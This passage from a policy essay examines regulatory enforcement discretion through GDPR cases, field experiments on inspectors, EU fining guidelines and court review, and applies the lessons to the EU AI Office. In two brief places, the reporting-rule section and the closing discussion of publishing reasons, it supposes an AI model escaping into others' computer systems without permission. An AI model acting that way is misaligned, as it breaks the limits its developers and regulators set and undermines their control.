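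A critic could see the missing fine as a sign of regulatory capture. Meta is a large employer in Dublin, and the draft would have spared it more than a billion euros. The EDPB's decision also provides an independent benchmark, which most allegations of capture lack. The draft's suspension of transfers could have hurt Meta more than any fine, since the company had warned investors that it might have to withdraw Facebook and Instagram from Europe. But an earlier judgment of the EU's Court of Justice had left Ireland little choice about stopping the transfers. Ireland had much more discretion over the fine, and it chose the most lenient option. However, there is no public evidence that Meta's lobbying led to that choice.

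Understaffing is the least convincing explanation, because the authority had completed the inquiry. The authority might have wanted to avoid the cost of defending a huge fine in court, but Meta was likely to challenge the suspension order anyway.

Legal caution is a more plausible explanation. Meta had relied on standard contract terms approved by the European Commission, so it could argue that it had acted in good faith. A court might have struck down the fine for that reason, and what happened to Luxembourg's fine on Amazon shows that this was a real risk. An order to stop the transfers would have been easier to defend because it didn't depend on whether Meta was to blame.

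The authority said that a fine on top of the suspension would go beyond what was appropriate, proportionate and necessary, and it may well have believed this. Forty-three authorities did not object to the lack of a fine, although some may only have wanted to avoid a dispute. Sweeney, who had no part in the decision, expressed a preference for product changes over fines almost four years later, which suggests that the idea is established inside the authority. The EDPB answered that Meta's breach had been systematic and continuous, and that other companies would learn from seeing it go unpunished.

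Records of Meta's contacts with the authority before July 2022 or earlier versions of the draft would help to choose between these readings. Without them, the best evidence is how Ireland treated similar cases later. Ireland itself proposed its 2025 fine on TikTok, which was also mostly for unlawful transfers. It may have been tougher on a Chinese-owned company than on Meta, or it may have learned in 2023 what the other authorities expected. The second explanation fits better, because Ireland had also fined Meta €251 million over a data breach in December 2024 without any instruction from the EDPB.

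## How can enforcement discretion be limited, and at what cost?

Irish regulators used their discretion to propose no fine for Meta, and Italian regulators used theirs to make OpenAI advertise on the radio. Taking discretion away to prevent decisions like these could also keep officials from spending their time where it does the most good. Two field experiments, on factories in India and restaurants around Seattle, help show which kinds of discretion are worth keeping, though neither involved AI.

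### Choosing the dirtiest factories

In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with a pollution regulator to test what happens when inspectors can no longer choose which plants to visit. According to the *Supplement to “The Value of Regulatory Discretion”* (2018), the regulator was the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, in western India, and the researchers randomly divided 960 plants, nearly half of them in textiles, into two equal groups. One group continued to receive a little over one inspection a year on average. The other received about twice as many, with the extra visits assigned at random. The officials who later decided whether to act against a plant didn't know which group it was in.

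Doubling the inspections made plants only slightly more likely to comply. The researchers think the extra inspections went to the wrong plants, because random inspections found fewer extreme polluters than inspections of plants the regulator chose.

The experiment had changed both the number of inspections and the regulator's freedom to choose which plants to inspect, so Duflo and colleagues built a model to separate the two effects. In the model, the regulator has a rough idea of how dirty each plant is and sends inspectors where they will reduce pollution most. Fitted to the Gujarat data, the model implies that half the plants get less than one inspection a year while the dirtiest may get ten, and that inspections chosen by the regulator cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones.

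The "three times" figure comes from a simulation, so it is only as reliable as the model. The regulator also had poor information, and the researchers conclude that better monitoring would reduce emissions. Even so, using inspectors' imperfect judgment about local factories to choose which ones to inspect worked much better than choosing at random.

Officials' choices after an inspection look less impressive. According to the supplement, they took no action about 83 percent of the time they could have, and about 70 percent of the time even after a reading more than five times the legal limit. Some of those plants may already have promised to install new equipment. Officials may also have been reluctant to use the only real punishment, an order to close, except in the worst cases. The researchers also sent some plants a letter reminding them of the emission limits, but it had no significant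 effect.

### Sixty percent disagreement about the same kitchen

Inspectors in Gujarat had a number to compare with the limit, but the officials Ho (2017) studied in *Does Peer Review Work?* had to interpret what they saw. Ho and Becky Elias, who managed food inspections in King County, which includes Seattle, randomly assigned half of the county's inspectors to peer review. For 16 weeks, these inspectors spent one day a week visiting restaurants with a randomly chosen colleague. The two scored violations separately and then compared results. The county used the disagreements to clarify parts of the health code and train staff.

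In *Making Street-Level Bureaucracy Work*, Ho and Elias (2019) report that paired inspectors cited major items differently in 60 percent of inspections, even when they saw identical conditions and agreed about the food risks. In one restaurant, two inspectors watched a cook make Caesar dressing with raw eggs and disagreed about whether it was a violation.

Peer review also changed what inspectors did when they worked alone. Across more than 28,000 independent inspections, inspectors in the programme detected 17 to 19 percent more violations than the control group. Ho explains that the increase came mainly from inspectors who had previously been reluctant to cite anyone. The programme therefore reduced differences between inspectors without a change in the health code, though Ho and Elias still found substantial variation afterwards. The higher count of violations doesn't prove that food became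 safer.

Enforcement in the Gujarat experiment was more effective when officials could decide whom to inspect. In the King County experiment, letting inspectors decide what counts as a violation mostly made a restaurant's result depend on which inspector visited. This suggests leaving officials fairly free to choose their targets while pressing them to interpret the law consistently during inspections.

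Neither result applies directly to AI. Gujarat's regulator had dealt with many of its plants for years, whereas the AI Office has had enforcement powers only since August. A regulator's bad hunch about AI would also be harder to notice, because no instrument measures whether a developer's cybersecurity is "adequate". King County had 11,000 establishments to inspect, enough to average out differences between them, but only a few companies make frontier models, and no two incidents are quite alike.

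Peer review is probably best suited to authorities that handle many similar cases, such as complaints about website trackers or, in future, recruitment software. It could also work at the AI Office if two teams assessed the same safety framework before seeing each other's conclusions. If all 36 people in the office's evaluation unit spent one day a week on this, the unit would lose the equivalent of three or four full-time staff, because each pair of teams would produce one assessment instead of two. That is a serious loss for a small office, though defending an eccentric reading of the law in court might take more resources.

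Europe's data protection authorities already review each other's cross-border cases, but only after the lead authority has investigated and drafted a decision. *Managing Street-Level Arbitrariness*, a review of the evidence by Ho and Sherman (2017), suggests that earlier review would help, since continuous methods such as peer review and monitoring tend to work better than audits and appeals afterwards. The evidence is thin, however, and they describe a trial in King County as the only randomised trial of peer review in a government agency.

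### What each limit is good for

Legislators and courts have other ways to restrain officials. Some address under-enforcement, where officials demand less than the law requires, and some address over-enforcement, where they demand more.

| Limit | What it mainly curbs | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| More specific rules | Both, for the conduct they cover | They age, and companies may aim only to tick the box |
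| Fining guidelines | Both, but only in the size of fines | Companies can budget for a breach |
| Court review | Over-enforcement, and under-enforcement where complainants can sue | Years of delay and more timid officials |
| Deadlines | Under-enforcement through delay | Shallow investigations |
| Private suits and several enforcers | Under-enforcement | Duplicated cases and sometimes ruinous damages |
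| Published reasons and policies | Both | Companies learn what officials tolerate |

### Turning principles into rules

A legislator can narrow discretion by replacing a principle with a rule. Schuett and colleagues recommend doing this gradually for frontier AI, though some requirements could be rules from the start. For each of nine safety practices, including model evaluations, security controls and vulnerability reporting, they consider how specific a requirement could be at most and who should specify it.

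Reporting is a good place to limit discretion. A rule could require a developer to tell the AI Office within 72 hours whenever its model enters someone else's computer system without permission. OpenAI and the Commission would have much less to argue about when a model escapes, since nobody would need to decide whether the harm was "serious". Developers would have to do some paperwork over trivial incidents, but the rule wouldn't dictate how they build anything.

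Training methods are a poor candidate for specific rules. Schuett and colleagues imagine a law that requires developers to fine-tune their models "using reinforcement learning from human feedback", a technique that rewards a model for answers people prefer. If a safer technique came along, developers would have to keep using the older one until the legislature amended the law.

The paper's case for starting with principles rests partly on the assumptions that many safety practices are still new and that developers are best placed to improve them. Those assumptions can stop being true for one practice while they hold for another. For example, once most developers protect model weights in much the same way, a regulator gains little by leaving the method open. The paper also assumes that developers' incentives don't match the public interest, so it recommends close supervision in the meantime.

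Kaplow's economic analysis favours rules where thousands of companies need the same answer, but more text doesn't always make officials more consistent. King County's inspectors disagreed with each other despite a model food code of nearly 800 pages. By one count that Ho cites, American nursing home inspectors had over a thousand regulations to enforce, and they coped partly by forgetting some of them. Ho and Sherman mention evidence that sentencing rules reduced differences between judges, but also that overly complex rules can increase differences between officials. A short rule about reporting an escape would probably improve consistency more than a 300-page testing manual.

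Even a perfect rule leaves officials free to ignore a breach. If the AI Office never checked whether developers had reported their escapes, the 72-hour rule would change little.

### How the EDPB turns a breach into a fine

Fining guidelines leave the law's duties vague but make the penalty more predictable. The EDPB had good reason to want this because, according to Slaughter and May's *EDPB provides insights on GDPR fine calculations*, most of the disputes that authorities brought to it involved the size of the penalty.

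The EDPB adopted its final guidelines on calculating GDPR fines in June 2023. The National Law Review describes a five-step method. The official identifies the conduct and whether it involves one breach or several, chooses a starting amount, adjusts it for aggravating and mitigating circumstances, and checks it against the legal maximum. The last step applies the GDPR's original, vague requirement that the fine be effective, proportionate and dissuasive.

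The starting amount of a fine depends on how serious the official thinks the breach is. Data Protection Report's *EDPB publishes guidance on calculating GDPR fines* (2022) sets out three bands, each a share of the legal maximum. A company with a turnover of €10 billion faces a maximum of €400 million for a breach subject to the 4 percent cap.

| Seriousness | Share of the maximum | Starting amount |
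|---|---|---|
| Low | 0–10% | €0–40 million |
| Medium | 10–20% | €40–80 million |
| High | 20–100% | €80–400 million |

Suppose two officials agree on every fact about a chatbot that leaked private conversations, but one rates the seriousness as medium and starts the fine at €60 million, while the other rates it as high and starts at €240 million. That rating determines most of the fine before either official considers whether the company apologised or had previously broken the law. Even two officials who both choose "high" can start €320 million apart.

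The guidelines also let authorities reduce the starting amount for smaller companies. The National Law Review reports that for a company with a turnover of up to €2 million, an authority may use 0.2 to 0.4 percent of the starting amount. The legal maximum fine for such a company is €20 million, so the starting amount for a highly serious breach would normally be between €4 million and €20 million. The reduction lowers that range to between €8,000 and €80,000. The authority doesn't have to make this reduction, so a small company's survival could depend on one official's choice.

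The WhatsApp case shows how much discretion the guidelines leave. Facebook's turnover in 2020 was about $86 billion, which gives a maximum fine of roughly $3.4 billion and a low band reaching up to about $340 million. Ireland's proposed fine of €30 million to €50 million and the €225 million it eventually imposed both fall within that band. The guidelines would have improved the process by making the authorities argue about a category first, but both sides could still have claimed to be following them.

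Under the EDPB's guidelines, each fine still depends on "a specific evaluation carried out in each case". A stricter formula would treat companies more equally, but it would also let them calculate the fine for a breach in advance and set the money aside. No fining formula affects how often authorities act, because an authority could follow the guidelines without ever opening a case.

### Who can take the regulator to court

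Companies have always been the main users of court review, but complainants in Europe now have a real right to it too. In the SCHUFA cases (C-26/22 and C-64/22), a German court had released two people from their remaining debts after insolvency. A public register showed this for six months. SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit agency, copied the information and kept it for three years, which could make it hard to rent a flat or get a loan. The two people asked SCHUFA to delete the information. When SCHUFA refused, they complained to the Hesse data protection authority, which found nothing wrong.

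The complainants sued the authority. The authority argued that a complaint was like a petition, so a court could check only whether the authority had handled it properly, not whether its decision was right. The EU's Court of Justice disagreed in December 2023, holding that national courts must review such decisions fully, on the facts and the law. It also held that SCHUFA couldn't keep the information for longer than the public register did. SCHUFA had already cut its retention period to six months that spring, after an adviser to the Court sided with the complainants.

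If the Hesse authority had won its argument, it could have made almost any lenient reading of the GDPR final simply by replying to complaints. Full court review prevents this, though authorities keep some choice of remedy, as the Court of Justice later confirmed in the savings bank case (C-768/21). In the United States, *Heckler v. Chaney* presumes that courts cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce, so complainants against a federal agency would have found it hard to get a court to review their case.

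WhatsApp used the courts against over-enforcement by challenging the EDPB's binding decision that had made Ireland increase the company's fine. The EU's General Court dismissed the case in December 2022 because it saw the EDPB's decision as an intermediate step, and it told WhatsApp to challenge the final Irish decision in Ireland. On 10 February 2026 the Court of Justice overruled the General Court (C-97/23 P). According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *GDPR* (2026), the EDPB's decision was final on the points in dispute, left Ireland no discretion over them, and directly changed WhatsApp's legal position.

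WhatsApp called the EDPB an "unelected authority" that should be accountable to the EU's courts, according to The Irish Times' *WhatsApp wins right to challenge €225m Irish privacy fine* (2026). It had a point, because otherwise a company could sue only the Irish authority, which had no say over the disputed parts of the decision.

WhatsApp took more than four years to win this argument. The Court of Justice sent the case back to the General Court, which must still decide whether WhatsApp broke the law. Meanwhile, other companies have to guess whether the EDPB's interpretation will be upheld.

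An authority with few lawyers may impose a modest fine that nobody will contest instead of a large one that its staff would spend years defending in court. A right of appeal for companies can therefore lead to some under-enforcement, especially if complainants find it harder to sue or can't afford to.

Judicial review is also limited to decisions, so it does not cover informal requests. When the White House asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6, there was no order for a judge to annul. The AI Office will face the same temptation to rely on meetings and suggestions, which are quick and leave little to challenge. The WhatsApp judgment should help a provider contest a binding decision, but not if the provider has simply agreed to an informal request.

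### Putting officials on a clock

If a regulator never decides a case, the complainant has no decision to appeal. EU legislators tried to address this with Regulation 2025/2518, which adds procedural rules for cross-border GDPR cases. It entered into force on 1 January 2026 and applies from April 2027. A lead authority will normally have 15 months to investigate and propose a decision, with up to 12 more for the most complex cases. The Irish inquiry into Tinder took almost seven years, so even the 27-month limit would be a large change.

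Deadlines mostly curb under-enforcement, because delay usually favours the company. It can keep using the data, and the product may no longer exist by the time the regulator decides. A quick decision also helps an innocent company, which would otherwise spend years under suspicion.

Officials may meet the deadline by doing less. Ho and Sherman describe the same problem in American job training centres, whose funders judged them partly by how many trainees had a job 13 weeks after finishing. Some centres picked applicants who would probably have found work anyway, although researchers disagree about how common this was. A data protection authority with 15 months might similarly investigate a chatbot's privacy notice, which takes an afternoon to read, but not how the developer trained the model. It could also settle more cases. The regulation lets authorities close a complaint early if the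 company has fixed the problem and the complainant doesn't object, and the EDPB (2026) plans guidelines on how to do this.

The effect of a deadline depends largely on what happens when an authority misses it. The GDPR already lets complainants go to court if an authority fails to handle their complaint or tells them nothing for three months. A missed deadline should make such a case easier to argue, but a judge can only order the authority to act faster. Without more staff, the authority will probably do so by moving people off other cases.

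### Letting other people enforce the law

Legislators can also stop relying on one regulator. Under the GDPR, people can sue a company directly for compensation, whatever their data protection authority decides. The Court of Justice held in *Österreichische Post* (2023) that a claimant must show actual damage, but it needn't be serious. In November 2024 Germany's Federal Court of Justice suggested about €100 for someone who had lost control of personal data when strangers scraped it from Facebook. Few people would hire a lawyer for €100, but if a million of them joined a collective action, the company could owe €100 million even if no regulator acted.

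Illinois has gone much further with biometric data such as fingerprints and face scans. Its Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 lets people sue without waiting for an official to make the violation a priority. They can claim $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one, without proving that it harmed them. Facebook paid $650 million to settle one case over its face recognition feature. It later shut the feature down but didn't cite the lawsuit as its reason.

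The same statute also shows that private enforcement can expose companies to excessive damages. In *Cothron v. White Castle* (2023), the Illinois Supreme Court held that an employer broke the law every time it scanned an employee's fingerprint without proper consent, not just the first time. White Castle, a hamburger chain, estimated that it might owe more than $17 billion to about 9,500 employees, or roughly $1.8 million each. A sensible official would not have sought that much. The court noted that judges could award less, and in 2024 the legislature limited each person to one recovery.

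Private claimants choose cases for the money or the publicity, so they have no reason to overlook a harmless breach. They are also badly placed to enforce duties that protect the public as a whole, such as preventing a model from helping to build a weapon, because nobody can claim damages for a disaster that hasn't happened. That is a reasonable argument for letting only attorneys general enforce the American states' frontier AI laws. The EU has allowed limited private enforcement by adding the AI Act to the laws under which approved consumer organisations can bring collective actions.

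A second public enforcer is a gentler backup. In 2019, Germany's competition authority ordered Facebook to stop combining people's data from different services without their consent, while the Irish data protection authority was still working on its own Facebook cases. The Court of Justice confirmed in 2023 that a competition authority may consider whether a dominant company has broken the GDPR, but it must consult the data protection authorities and may not contradict a decision they have already made. This condition matters because a company can comply with the stricter of two regulators, but not with two that make opposite demands. Without it, having several enforcers would also push the effective obligation towards whatever the most demanding one wanted. That would help if another regulator were captured, but would do little to limit an overzealous one.

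### Explaining decisions in public

An official who publishes reasons for a decision finds it harder to treat the next company differently. In EU law, published guidelines can also legally limit a regulator's discretion. The Court of Justice held in *Dansk Rørindustri* (2005), a price-fixing cartel case, that once the Commission publishes guidelines on how it will set fines, it can't depart from them in a particular case without a good reason. If the Commission published a similar policy on the AI Act, covering when it opens cases and how it treats a company that reports its own accident, providers could probably hold it to that policy in court.

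Publishing reasons for not acting would be at least as useful. Regulators usually announce fines but drop cases quietly, so outsiders see only the strict decisions, while companies with good lawyers also hear about the lenient ones. If the AI Office closed an inquiry into a developer's test environment and explained why, competitors would learn what was good enough, and critics could judge the reasoning. The EDPB's plan for more consistent enforcement statistics should also help, though less, by making it easier to notice an authority that rarely acts.

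Publishing enforcement policies and reasons also has drawbacks. If a regulator announces that it ignores breaches below a certain size, every company learns how large a breach it can get away with. For frontier models, someone might also use a full account of how a system escaped to repeat the escape, so the regulator would have to keep some reasons confidential.

King County ran into another problem when it made restaurants display their food safety ratings. Ho and Elias compared official inspections with those of independent contractors, who recorded hazards without reporting them to the restaurants. After the ratings began, official inspectors cited fewer critical violations, but the contractors didn't find a matching improvement in the kitchens. The inspectors had apparently become more reluctant to record violations that would affect a publicly displayed rating. After 18 months, the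 ratings had had no appreciable effect on food poisoning.

If an AI regulator published a safety grade for each developer, its staff would probably be as reluctant to give bad grades as restaurant inspectors are. They would also face more pressure from the companies, since a bad grade could hurt a developer far more than it hurts a restaurant. Officials would have less reason to soften their findings if the regulator published the reasoning behind each decision instead of a score.
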